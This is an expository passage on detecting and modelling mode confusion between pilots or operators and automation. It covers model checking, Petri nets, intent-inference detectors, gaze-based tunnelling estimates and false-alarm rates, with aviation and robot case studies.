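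To test this, Rushby states a condition that should hold in every state:

$$\text{pilot expects a level-off} \iff \text{capture is armed} \ \lor\ \text{pitch mode is levelling off}$$

He then gave both descriptions to Murφ, a program from Stanford University that fires the possible events in every order until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. It found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the late 1990s:

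| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

This is the captain's mistake without the altitudes and speeds. Rushby could leave those out because the surprise depends only on the order of the mode changes. His description allows impossible sequences, such as reaching the target and then approaching it. This looseness is safe when checking that a bad state never occurs. It can produce false alarms, which the analyst removes by adding detail, but it can't make the check miss a flaw that the stricter description would contain.

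The method was more informative when Rushby used it to test repairs. Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand, using a list of design features that tend to confuse operators, and had suggested keeping capture armed until altitude hold engages. Rushby made that change and ran the search again, and each repair exposed another mismatch:

| Design | Sequence found | Pilot's model | Autopilot |
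|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, near the target, select vertical speed | Will level off | Keeps climbing |
| Capture stays armed until altitude hold engages | Arm capture, press altitude hold | Capture still armed | Capture disarmed |
| Altitude hold suspends capture but leaves it armed | Arm capture, near the target, press the capture button again | Capture cancelled | Still levels off |
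| Autopilot ignores the capture button while levelling off | None | | |

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might disturb other behaviour, but they did not report the problem with altitude hold in their manual review. Each automated search took a quarter of a second or less.

The search finds no error after the last repair partly because Rushby's code assumes pilots know the button does nothing at that point. The rule that makes the autopilot ignore the button also stops the button from changing the mental model. A pilot who didn't know the button was being ignored would press it, expect the level-off to be cancelled and be surprised again.

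Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief about capture at random. The search then found numerous errors. He added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the modelled pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action. This result depends on the pilot reading the light each time and on nothing changing between the glance and the action. In the original incident, the mode change and the captain's action were a tenth of a second apart, so a light on the original design would probably not have prevented his error.

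### Where the mental model comes from

Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais regard the need to assume one as a serious limit of this approach. Rushby and his co-authors reply that they are looking for designs that invite errors, not describing any particular pilot. A generic model is more useful for this than an individual's. An analyst can take one from the training manual, which is meant to give pilots such a model, or from a simple requirement, for instance that a button should alternately switch something on and off.

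This reply is convincing when the search finds a mismatch, because if the autopilot departs from what its manual describes, the designer has something to fix, whatever individual pilots believe. It is weaker when the search finds nothing, because real pilots may have simplified the manual's model further or learned a different one on another aircraft. Rushby suggests testing some of these variants, for example by checking the mental model of one airliner against the autopilot of another to find what pilots must relearn. He also proposes measuring how hard the system is to operate by the size of the smallest adequate mental model.

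He did not claim to have described the real MD-88 autopilot accurately, and his models had only 7 to 14 reachable states. Model checkers can handle tens of millions, so size alone need not rule out larger designs. It is harder to write descriptions of the automation and the operator that are worth searching.

### Places, tokens and firing

Pizziol and colleagues modelled the MD-88 incident as a Petri net. They included only the actions the pilot and the autopilot could take and what each action required, not what the pilot thought.

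A Petri net consists of places, which stand for conditions, and transitions, which stand for changes. A token in a place means that the condition holds. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. When every place leading into a transition has enough tokens, the transition can fire. Firing removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places the transition leads to. If $m(p)$ is the number of tokens in place $p$, and transition $t$ takes $I(p,t)$ tokens from it and puts in $O(p,t)$, then $t$ can fire only if $m(p) \ge I(p,t)$ for every place, and afterwards

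$$m'(p) = m(p) - I(p,t) + O(p,t).$$

The arrangement of tokens, called the marking, is the state of the whole system. In a Petri net, the pilot and the autopilot each have their own tokens, and shared transitions show where they must act together. A state machine could hold the same information, but as a single list of states. The word "conflict" has a narrower meaning in this field. According to *Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations* (2025), two transitions are in conflict if both can fire but each would use up a token the other needs.

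For the MD-88, the tokens move as follows:

| Event | Who causes it | Where the relevant tokens are afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Capture not armed |
| Target set, then vertical speed and airspeed selected | Pilot | Capture armed; airspeed mode |
| Aircraft nears the target | Autopilot | Levelling-off mode |
| Vertical speed selected | Pilot | Vertical speed mode |
| Aircraft reaches the target | | No change |

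In the last row, the autopilot should enter altitude hold. That transition needs a token in either "capture armed" or "levelling-off mode", but both are empty, so the event has no effect and the aircraft keeps climbing. The autopilot's half of the net is stuck, although the pilot can still act, as the captain did when he pressed altitude hold. Pizziol and colleagues call this an epistemic conflict, because neither side was informed of what the other's actions had cancelled.

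### A helicopter in the rain

Their other example happened by chance in July 2011, while a team at Onera was testing the planning software of the unmanned helicopter whose safety pilot could cut off the automation. The helicopter was to fly to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma in that order. The software and the human team each recorded the current phase. When the helicopter reached alpha, the software would move to phase 2 and send a message to the ground station, which would update the team's procedure to phase 2.

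It began to rain on the way to alpha, and the safety pilot took over to land by hand. Before landing, he happened to fly over alpha. The software, which could not detect that he had taken over, registered the waypoint and moved to phase 2. Its message to the ground had no effect because the team's procedure allowed such updates only during automated flight.

When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back. The team expected the helicopter to continue to alpha, but it turned towards beta. They took this for a failure and began to panic. About a dozen people besides the pilots were supporting the test, and none of them worked out what the helicopter was doing.

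In the Petri net, the team's transition from phase 1 to phase 2 is dead, meaning it can never fire again, because it needs the message from waypoint alpha, which will not come again. A more obvious problem is that the software has a token in phase 2 while the team has one in phase 1. Pizziol and colleagues search for dead transitions rather than contradictory beliefs like these because a program can find dead transitions from the structure of the net. To search for contradictory beliefs, someone would first have to list every pair of places that contradict each other, which is hardly possible in a large model.

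### The general pattern

In both incidents, something changes in the machine and the person does not learn of it. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) models this as a pattern with two tokens, one for the autopilot's actual state and one for the state the pilot believes it is in.

A simplified version needs four places. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the autopilot's possible states, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the pilot's matching beliefs. Tokens start in $A_1$ and $P_1$.

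| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Shared change | $A_1$ and $P_1$ | $A_2$ and $P_2$ |
| Shared return | $A_2$ and $P_2$ | $A_1$ and $P_1$ |
| Hidden change | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |

As long as only the shared transitions fire, the two tokens move together and the pilot can switch back and forth indefinitely. After the hidden change, the tokens are in $A_2$ and $P_1$. The shared change needs a token in $A_1$ and the shared return needs one in $P_2$, so both are dead. A dead transition is a sign that the two records no longer match. It does not mean that the controls will jam, since a real button would usually still work whatever the pilot believed.

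The hidden change may give no feedback at all, which is a defect in the design, or it may give feedback that the pilot misses, which is only a vulnerability. The net treats the two alike. Pizziol and colleagues add two variants to cover other faults that accident studies have identified:

- With an authority limit, the pilot changes the state from 1 to 2, and the autopilot then silently changes it back. The pilot still believes it is in state 2.
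- With a side effect, the pilot's action changes one setting as intended and also changes another without the pilot knowing. For example, selecting a new lateral mode may alter the vertical guidance.

The program has to search for individual dead transitions, because a search for deadlocks can miss a conflict. *SkiNet, A Petri Net Generation Tool* (2022), which deals with the skills of autonomous robots, defines a deadlock as a marking in which no transition can fire. If there is one, the model checker returns the sequence of transitions that leads to it. It found none in the tool's example, because some external events could always occur again. An aircraft model with recurring events would pass the same test even if the pilot's belief were permanently out of date.

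The designer can repair the design by removing the hidden change, so that the machine changes state only when both sides take part, or by adding feedback that moves the pilot's token too. Feedback is the less certain repair, because a person can miss or misread it. But the hidden change cannot always be removed. Autopilots disconnect when an aircraft exceeds its speed limit because their control laws cannot fly it safely above that limit, and waiting for the pilot's agreement would not help.

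### Testing three predicted conflicts

To find out whether dead transitions cause trouble for real pilots, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot that combined features of several existing ones. They analysed its Petri net, found three dead transitions, and built a 15-minute simulator flight that would trigger all three.

In the level-off conflict, air traffic control told the pilot to level off at once because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The aircraft's speed was close to its limit, so the autopilot began to climb at 1,000 feet a minute to slow down. The display showed the new vertical speed in red, but the researchers assumed in the model that pilots would miss it.

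In the disconnection conflict, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit when it was 300 feet below its target altitude. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft continued to climb. The simulator could not sound two alarms together, so the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm.

The descent conflict combined two automatic responses. The aircraft came close to its speed limit while descending, which should have made the autopilot climb. But climbing was inconsistent with the target altitude, which was below the aircraft, so the autopilot levelled off instead.

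Ten general aviation pilots took part, with between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying. They knew that abnormal situations would occur. Each had a 20-minute tutorial on all three automatic behaviours and had to explain the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice. The researchers then provoked the three situations during an hour of simulator training, and the test began only after the pilots could explain them and recover.

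| Conflict | Pilots who faced it | Noticed it | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Two pilots each avoided one of the conflicts. One foresaw the speed problem during the level-off and slowed down. The other never reached the critical speed in the descent because he had not followed the speed instruction correctly.

The paper's abstract and tables give different counts of the pilots who noticed each conflict. According to the abstract, eight pilots missed the level-off conflict and all ten noticed the one in the descent. In the tables, seven missed the first and eight of nine noticed the second. Part of the difference may come from the debriefing, in which all eight pilots who had climbed too high said they had not noticed the conflict, although one of them had reacted during the flight in a way that the researchers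 counted as noticing. The text and tables agree on the numbers of solved conflicts.

Although the pilots had practised the recoveries just before the test, most failed in two of the three situations. During the level-off they were busy entering instructions into the autopilot and paid little attention to the altitude. Before the disconnection they had less to do and were watching the altimeter because they were close to their target. All noticed that the aircraft had not levelled off, but half took at least 18 seconds to do anything useful, even though pressing the autopilot button would have been enough. In the descent they noticed something was wrong, but only one said he had understood it, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

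The descent result also shows a weakness in the model by Pizziol and colleagues, which assumes that pilots know the autopilot's logic and draw the right conclusion from any feedback they perceive. These pilots had just shown that they knew the logic, but most still could not explain a level-off that resulted from two rules combined.

### How far the experiment supports the method

The results show that conflicts predicted from a Petri net can happen and that trained pilots can fail to resolve them, but they are less informative about how often this happens. An exact 95% confidence interval for the share of pilots who would resolve the disconnection conflict runs from about 35% to 93%. For each of the other two conflicts, it runs from less than 1% to about 48%. General aviation pilots also have less experience with automation than airline crews, but the briefing and practice probably made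 the task easier than it would be on an ordinary flight.

All the pilots met the conflicts in the same order, and each conflict came in a different phase of flight with a different workload. The differences between conflicts were statistically significant, but they may be due to the workload or to earlier events in the flight. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing each conflict under several levels of workload.

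The experiment also did not compare the predicted conflicts with mode changes that the analysis had classed as harmless. If pilots had missed those just as often, the search for dead transitions would have added little to a list of everything the autopilot does by itself. All three predicted conflicts followed the basic pattern, so the variants for authority limits and side effects remain untested.

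Pizziol and colleagues state that their approach produces no false positives, because every situation it finds is one that may remain unsolved. This is a modest claim, since almost any unnoticed change may remain unsolved. They do not claim that the analysis finds every possible conflict. A mode or event that the analyst left out of the net cannot produce a dead transition. Rushby's search is likewise exhaustive only within the descriptions it is given.

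Neither method ranks its findings. The three dead transitions look alike in the net, but seven of ten pilots solved one conflict and one of nine solved each of the others. The risk also depends on how often the triggering event occurs. Suppose an overspeed just below the target altitude happens once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). If 30% of pilots then fail to stop the climb, there will be three missed altitudes per million hours, some of which would bring two aircraft close together. A designer has to get the overspeed rate from flight records and the pilots' failure rate from experiments. Aviation rules require a catastrophic event to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, so even a conflict that most pilots solve may be unacceptable.

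The lack of a ranking becomes a problem when a search returns many results, because somebody has to decide which to fix first. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities in the specification of a system for drivers. They found 23 transitions for which two manufacturers could follow the specification and still build systems that behave differently. Another check found 52 transitions that broke at least one rule for telling the driver what state the system is in. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time, which can add the speeds and altitudes that a model of mode changes leaves out.

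### Better models of the operator

The two methods make different assumptions about the pilot and so miss different errors. Rushby's pilot has a simplified idea of the autopilot's logic. The search will not find errors made by a pilot who understands the logic perfectly but overlooks a change, unless the analyst adds slips of memory, as Rushby did with the forgetful pilot. The pilot in the 2014 Petri net understands the logic and may overlook a change, but does not misinterpret what they see.

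Pizziol and colleagues propose relaxing their assumption with a possibilistic Petri net, which can represent uncertainty about where a token is. When the autopilot changes from state 1 to state 2 and shows this on a display, the pilot's token could be in state 2 if the pilot read the display correctly, still in state 1 if the pilot missed the feedback, or in some state 3 if the pilot misread it. The net keeps all three possibilities and ranks them by plausibility, so it does not need exact probabilities. Their model treats missed feedback as more likely than a slip.

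Such a net could also work backwards from an action that looks wrong. In the MD-88 incident, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel during the level-off, which he would have had no reason to do if he wanted to stop at 5,000 feet and knew the current mode. The action makes sense if he missed the change to the levelling-off mode, because with capture still armed the wheel would only have changed the rate of climb. The program would therefore identify the missed display change as the likely cause. In 2014 this model was still under development and not ready for flight tests.

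More recently, researchers have tried to learn the operator model instead of writing it by hand. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, started with a driver simulated in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. A learning algorithm presented the simulated driver with sequences of short and long gaps to the car in front and recorded how the driver accelerated or braked. It treated two histories as the same state if the driver responded identically to everything that followed. When random tests showed that the learned model and the simulation differed, the algorithm split a state. With four sizes of gap, the learned model had 13 states and 52 transitions.

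The researchers then used a program to construct a controller that would keep the car from hitting the one in front, whatever the learned driver model did. The controller does not intervene when there is no hazard, prompts the driver at low risk and brakes at high risk. This approach replaces an assumed mental model with one that an algorithm derived from behaviour, but that behaviour came from another program, ACT-R. If ACT-R drives unlike a person, the learned model will too. The case was also simple, with two cars in a single lane, and the researchers added the driver's timing by hand. They have not yet applied the step that would refine the learned model when the controller fails in the full simulation.

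In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) keep the operator model simple and test what happens when it is wrong. Their system monitors an aircraft's position sensors and alerts the pilot when the one in use becomes unreliable, for example when tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The pilot and the system each have a contract that lists what they may assume and what they must do in return. The pilot must accept or reject each alert within a set time.

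They then let the modelled pilot stay silent, and the analysis produced a counterexample with only two steps. The system kept using the unreliable sensor, although a reliable one was available, because the pilot had neither agreed nor disagreed. Both sides were waiting, so this is not a conflict between opposed actions, but it shows how much a design can depend on a person answering. In the simulated version, the system can switch sensors by itself if the pilot hasn't answered after five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This ends the wait but introduces an automatic change that a busy pilot might miss, so the designer would also have to check the new version for hidden changes.

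Because no operator model is complete, some engineers combine analysis of the design with checks in operation. *IDDMBSE* (2026) argues for using model checking, testing and monitoring together. Model checking needs simplifications that quickly lose accuracy, tests cannot prove that faults are absent, and monitoring alone does not shape the design. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with a software monitor that warns before a dangerous mode change, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes the team's proof that the monitor's code matches its specification. Somebody still has to identify the dangerous changes first, because the proof does not establish that the specification lists them all.

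## Detecting a conflict while the system is running

To catch conflicts that the designer did not list in advance, software has to detect during operation that the operator and the automation are working towards different goals. It can look for a mismatch between what the operator has asked for and what the machine is doing, and for signs that the operator has not noticed it. It needs both, because a pilot who has seen a mismatch may already be correcting it, and a pilot who is absorbed in one display is not in conflict with the autopilot if it is doing what the pilot wants.

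### What the pilot set and what the aircraft does

*Information inference for cyber-physical systems with application to aviation safety* (Lee, 2016) quotes a crew's report to a NASA safety database. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when air traffic control told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the autopilot had already begun to level off for 27,000. In that mode, it accepts a new target only if the target lies beyond the altitude at which the levelling-off began. Setting 24,000 therefore cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute with no upper limit. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 26,500 to 28,500 feet would take almost seven minutes.

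Lee, Hwang and Leiden (2015), in *Intent Inference-Based Flight-Deck Human-Automation Mode-Confusion Detection*, proposed detecting such cases by comparing the pilot's intent with the automation's. In the version that Lee describes, each intent has three parts. The vertical part is to climb, descend or hold altitude, the lateral part is to turn left, turn right or hold heading, and the speed part is to accelerate, decelerate or hold speed. This gives 27 possible intents. At each time step $k$, the software estimates the pilot's intent $\hat I_p$ and the automation's intent $\hat I_a$, and reports mode confusion when

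$$\hat I_p(k) \neq \hat I_a(k).$$

Each estimate of the pilot's intent updates the previous one using the pilot's inputs and the state of the aircraft. If a pilot who has been holding altitude sets a higher target altitude and then presses the vertical speed button, the vertical part of the estimate changes to "climb".

The automation's intent depends on the aircraft's motion and the active flight mode. Lee assumes that the detector cannot read the mode and must infer it from noisy measurements. Each mode has its own Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the next measurement and corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. A mode becomes more probable when its filter predicts well, as a procedure does in a hidden Markov model. However, the probability of switching modes depends on the aircraft's state. A switch to levelling off is likely only when the altitude $h$ is within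 a set distance $\delta$ of the target $H$ ($|H-h| \le \delta$).

Measurement noise delays the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft at 10,000 feet is equally likely to be holding altitude or climbing at 300 feet a minute, and that altitude readings have a standard deviation of 20 feet. After four seconds, the predicted altitudes for the two modes are only 20 feet apart, and a reading that matches the climb prediction exactly raises the probability of a climb from 50% to 62%. After ten seconds, the gap is 50 feet, and such a reading raises the probability to 96%. If the aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, the gap reaches 50 feet in a second and a half. A Kalman filter combines many readings and would do better, but slow departures still take longer to detect than fast ones.

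Lee tested the detector on simulations of two incidents, the missed descent and an unwanted reset of the target airspeed, and reports that it could identify such problems in real time. Both simulations included a conflict, so they do not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on an ordinary flight.

False alarms could be common if a designer applied the comparison literally. When a pilot sets a lower altitude during a climb, the aircraft takes a few seconds to stop climbing, and the intents differ during those seconds although nothing is wrong. The designer could require a mismatch to last for 15 seconds, for example, before the alert sounds. In the incident above, the aircraft would have climbed only 75 feet in that time.

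The same delay would have made the detector useless in the MD-88 incident. The aircraft was climbing towards the captain's target of 5,000 feet, so the captain's intent and the autopilot's were both "climb" until it passed that altitude. At 4,000 feet a minute, an alert 15 seconds later would have come at 6,000 feet, but the captain noticed the problem himself at 5,000. A detector that also checked whether anything would stop the climb could have warned him earlier, but this one reduces the autopilot's behaviour to "climb", which discards that information.

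### Learning the automation's intent from data

Lee's detector requires a model of the aircraft's motion in every flight mode and the rules for switching between modes. *Automation Intent Inference Using the GFHMM for Flight Deck Mode Confusion Detection* (Lyu, Nandiganahalli and Hwang, 2018) replaces both with a generalised fuzzy hidden Markov model (GFHMM). The GFHMM needs no prior probabilistic model of the flight modes because an algorithm learns its parameters from flight data (Lyu, *Flight deck human-automation mode confusion detection*).

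In fuzzy logic, an observation can belong to several categories to different degrees. The learning algorithm, fuzzy c-means clustering, groups similar observations and gives each one a degree of membership in every group. In its usual form, membership falls with the square of the distance from the group's centre. Suppose the centres for "hold altitude" and "climb" are at vertical speeds of 0 and 600 feet a minute. A reading of 200 is twice as far from "climb" as from "hold altitude", so its membership is 0.2 in "climb" and 0.8 in "hold altitude". A reading of 300, the rate in the missed descent, belongs equally to both. The hidden Markov part can then use earlier readings to favour one group.

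Lyu infers the pilot's intent more simply, by comparing the target the pilot has set with the aircraft's current state. If the target is below the aircraft, the pilot wants to descend. Lyu reports using flight data to validate the inference of both intents and the detection of mode confusion.

Using the target in this way assumes that the pilot entered it correctly. If a pilot who means to descend to 24,000 feet dials in 25,000 by mistake, the autopilot will follow that setting and the detector will find no mismatch. The detector can also miss conflicts because its categories are broad. A pilot who wants to descend at 1,000 feet a minute and an autopilot that is descending at 3,000 would both be assigned the intent "descend".

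Other methods learn what normal flights look like and do not estimate the pilot's intent. Vaidya, in *Unsupervised learning framework for large-scale flight data analysis*, clusters recorded airline data to find possible problems between pilots and automation. Lee objects that an expert has to sort the results, since an anomaly may come from a mechanical failure or from noise. Lee also objects that the method works only after an airline has collected data from enough flights. George Mason University (2026) describes a cockpit device that would learn from past flights but work during the current one. It would calculate the probability that a change in the automation's configuration is erroneous and show the result on a single display, because the relevant indications are now scattered around the cockpit. Without an estimate of intent, the device might also flag an unusual configuration that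 the pilot chose for a good reason.

### When the pilot acts against the automation

A pilot's reaction can also reveal a conflict. Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015), in *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, induced mode confusion in a flight simulator at Purdue University. Participants who did not know the details of the experiment flew three instrument approaches. Differences between the approaches forced them to use the automation to join the glideslope (the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway) from above. They reacted to the confusion with control inputs that opposed the automation's goal.

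A detector could look for such opposed inputs, but Thomas and colleagues conclude that further experiments are needed to find a general marker of mode confusion in aircraft data. A pilot may understand the mode and still oppose the automation deliberately, for example to avoid a bird. A pilot who has not noticed the conflict has no reason to oppose the automation. In the missed descent, the crew made no correction for several minutes, so opposed inputs would have revealed the conflict only after the crew knew about it.

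Research on automated driving has a similar difficulty. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) questions how robust assessments of drivers' mode awareness are, because researchers often infer it from behaviour. A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel may know that the car is in manual mode, or may always drive that way.

### When an expected reaction does not come

A detector can instead start from an event that should make the crew act. *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes an incident during an approach. The aircraft was 1,200 feet above the ground when the pilot who was not flying selected a new waypoint. The autopilot left its approach mode and held the current descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute. The crew did not notice the change immediately, and the aircraft levelled off at around 400 feet. Comparing intents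 would have found nothing wrong before the aircraft levelled off, because the crew wanted to descend and the aircraft was descending, although it was no longer following the approach.

The proposed assistant tracks the aircraft and the crew's actions in one Petri net. When the autopilot disconnects or changes mode to protect the aircraft's speed, the assistant starts a timer and predicts which situations should follow. For example, if an overspeed during a climb disconnects the autopilot, the crew should extend the speed brakes, slow down and re-engage the autopilot. The assistant reports a conflict if the timer runs out before the crew has finished, because they may have forgotten the last step.

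It also reports a conflict if the crew re-engages the autopilot but the resulting mode is not among those predicted. This can happen if the aircraft has already passed its target altitude. The autopilot then goes into vertical speed mode and continues to climb, although the crew would expect it to return to the target.

The paper describes the design, which Dehais and colleagues had not yet tested with pilots in a simulator. In such a test, a short timer would interrupt crews who were about to act, while a longer one would give the aircraft more time to deviate from its path.

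### A robot that turned for home

A missing reaction suggests that the operator has not noticed, but measurements of the operator might reveal this sooner. Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace university, in which 13 people each remotely supervised a ground robot while it searched for targets. The robot could navigate, avoid obstacles and detect a target by itself. Once it detected one, the operator had to take manual control and identify the target on a panoramic video display.

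While the operator was doing this, the experimenter triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure made the robot head back to base on its own. On the screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and "Back to base" appeared in green.

Nine of the 13 operators did not understand what the robot was doing. Eye tracking showed that they had not looked at any of the three indications. They kept trying to steer towards the target while the robot kept trying to return to base. Tessier and Dehais classify this as competition for authority over the robot's movement.

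They attribute the operators' failure to attentional tunnelling, in which attention stays fixed on one task or display for so long that the person misses important signals elsewhere. The experiment's design favoured this, because the alarms were visual, two of them were small changes of colour or text, and the alarms came just when the operator needed the video most. The result shows that most operators can miss such a change under these conditions, but a loud alarm or a less demanding task might have changed the figure.

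The importance of tunnelling in real accidents is harder to establish. Dehais and colleagues cite a French accident-investigation report that linked over 40% of deaths in civil air crashes to perseveration, which means pursuing one objective despite evidence against it. Tessier and Dehais give what seems to be the same figure for attentional tunnelling and limit it to light aircraft. The two conditions overlap, but a pilot can perseverate without tunnelling, for example by seeing a warning clearly and continuing anyway.

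### Estimating tunnelling from gaze and heart rate

To detect tunnelling automatically, Tessier and Dehais and their colleagues combined five measurements from the robot experiment:

- the share of time the operator spent looking at the video
- the number of areas of the screen the operator looked at within a set period
- the number of times the operator's gaze moved between areas in that period
- heart rate
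- the standard deviation of the heart rate

Rules written by experts combine the three gaze measurements into a score for focus and the two heart measurements into a score for cardiac stress. Further rules combine these two scores into an estimate of tunnelling. The rules use fuzzy logic, so an operator can be partly focused. A simple rule might set tunnelling to the lower of the two scores. An operator with a focus of 0.9 and a stress of 0.8 would then score 0.8, while one with the same focus but a stress of 0.3 would score 0.3, so calm concentration would not trigger an alert.

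Tessier and Dehais show that for one operator, who never understood the conflict, the alert level rose from low to high during manual control and stayed there until the end. For another, who understood it, the level also rose to high during manual control. It began to fall only after the conflict had ended, reaching medium in about five seconds and low about five seconds later.

Tessier and Dehais regard both curves as consistent with the operators' behaviour. But the estimated level was already high for both operators when the battery alarm appeared, so it could not have predicted which of them would miss the alarm. Until the second operator resolved the conflict, the estimate could equally have reflected concentration on a demanding task. Two examples are also too few to calculate the estimate's accuracy.

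*Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* (Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues, 2024) tested a measure that needs only an eye tracker. Twenty people used a NASA simulation that combines several cockpit-like tasks, and 15 of them provided usable data. To encourage tunnelling, the researchers added a scoring game to the task of keeping a cursor in position. They counted an episode of tunnelling when a person missed an alarm and did nothing on the other tasks for more than 20 seconds. About half of the participants had at least one episode, for a total of 15 episodes.

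The measure is based on sample entropy, which indicates how hard a signal is to predict. The software looks for pairs of short stretches of the gaze recording that match for $m$ readings, then checks how many still match when it adds one more reading. With $P_m$ and $P_{m+1}$ for the probabilities of a match,

$$SE = -\ln\frac{P_{m+1}}{P_m}.$$

The entropy is 0.51 if 60% of the matching pairs still match after another reading, and 1.20 if only 30% do. Grivel and colleagues add up the entropies of the original recording and of smoothed versions with fewer readings, which bring out slower patterns. They improve the filter used for the smoothing.

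In most cases, entropy was higher during tunnelling than in the normal state. It fell in four cases with the standard filter and in two or three with the new ones. The new filters also gave lower $p$-values for the difference between the two states, so the averages were easier to tell apart. These values do not measure how many episodes a detector would catch in a new person or how often it would raise a false alarm. Use in a cockpit would also be difficult because the researchers could label tunnelling only after someone had missed an alarm and 20 seconds had passed, while a useful detector would have to recognise it before then.

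### Removing what the operator is looking at

Even if a system detects tunnelling perfectly, another alarm may not help, because people in this state miss alarms. Dehais and colleagues therefore proposed removing information instead. Their "cognitive countermeasure" briefly replaces the display that holds the operator's attention with a short message.

Tessier and Dehais report a second robot experiment that tested the idea with 11 operators. When the battery failed, the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" replaced the panoramic video for four seconds. In the example they show, the operator glanced at the battery icon within one second. Nine operators immediately gave control back to the robot. The other two said the message had made them understand the conflict, but they thought they had enough time to continue before the battery ran out.

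In the first experiment, at most four of 13 people understood what was happening in time to hand back control. Even if the number was four, a difference as large as the one between four of 13 and nine of 11 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the countermeasure had no effect and the groups were otherwise alike. Using separate groups also avoids making the countermeasure look better than it is, because a person who has been through one battery failure will watch for the next.

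But the two groups took part in separate experiments, and nothing in the account indicates that the researchers assigned people to them at random. The second group may have had more practice, different instructions or more experience with robots. A stronger test would randomly assign people to the two conditions in a single experiment.

The countermeasure removed the video and showed a message in its place, and the comparison also cannot show which of these worked. The message stated the problem in words where the operator was already looking, while the original alarms were elsewhere on the screen. A message laid over the video without hiding it might have worked just as well, and testing a third group with that display would show whether removing the video adds anything. Operators cannot steer without video, and some may have handed back control partly for that reason.

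The battery failure triggered the countermeasure, so the experiment did not test whether an estimate of tunnelling could trigger it at the right moment. Tessier and Dehais leave combining online detection with the response to future work.

The two operators who kept control also show that informing people does not always end a conflict. Their goals and the robot's were still opposed, but the operators now knew it. A gaze detector might not distinguish them from the operators in the first experiment who had noticed nothing, since they would have gone back to watching the video, like those operators.

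### Rare conflicts and false alarms

The experimenters gave every operator a conflict, whereas most real flights have none. This changes what an alert means. Based on De Boer and Dekker's survey, an airline pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years, or roughly once in 1,000 flights. Suppose that dangerous conflicts are equally frequent and that a detector finds 95% of them, but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the flights without one. Over 100,000 flights, the results would be:

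| | Flights | Flights with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| With a conflict | 100 | 95 |
| Without a conflict | 99,900 | 1,998 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or 4.5%, would be genuine. Although the detector is right on about 98% of all flights, a pilot who ignored every alert would usually be correct. Half of the alerts would be genuine if the detector raised a false alarm on only about one in 1,050 conflict-free flights.

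Frequent checks make false alarms harder to avoid. A detector that compares intents once a second makes 7,200 comparisons on a two-hour flight. If each comparison has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 7% of flights will have at least one. Successive errors are likely to be related, which would lower that share, but the accuracy of a single comparison is still a poor guide to how many alerts a crew will hear.

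The designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but this also reduces successful alerts. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare show this tradeoff by plotting the probability of a successful alert against the probability of a false alarm at different thresholds. To improve both, the designer needs better evidence, which a second signal can provide.

| | Operator seems aware | Operator seems unaware |
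|---|---|---|
| Intents differ | The operator may be correcting the mismatch or may have chosen it | Probably an unnoticed conflict |
| Intents agree | Normal operation | No conflict now, but the operator may miss the next change |

The detector could sound an alert only if the intents differ and the operator also shows signs of tunnelling. If the tunnelling estimate in the example is high in 90% of the real conflicts and 10% of the false mismatches, about 86 of the 95 genuine alerts and 200 of the 1,998 false ones would remain. The share of alerts that are genuine would rise from 4.5% to 30%, but the detector would miss nine more conflicts.

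This improvement depends on errors in the two signals being independent, and they may not be. During a busy approach, the pilot may change several targets in quick succession, which can cause false mismatches, while concentrating on one display, which can cause a fixed gaze. In the robot experiment, the tunnelling estimate was high during manual control even before anything had gone wrong. If the estimate were high in half of the false mismatches instead of a tenth, about 1,000 false alerts would remain and only 8% of all alerts would be genuine.

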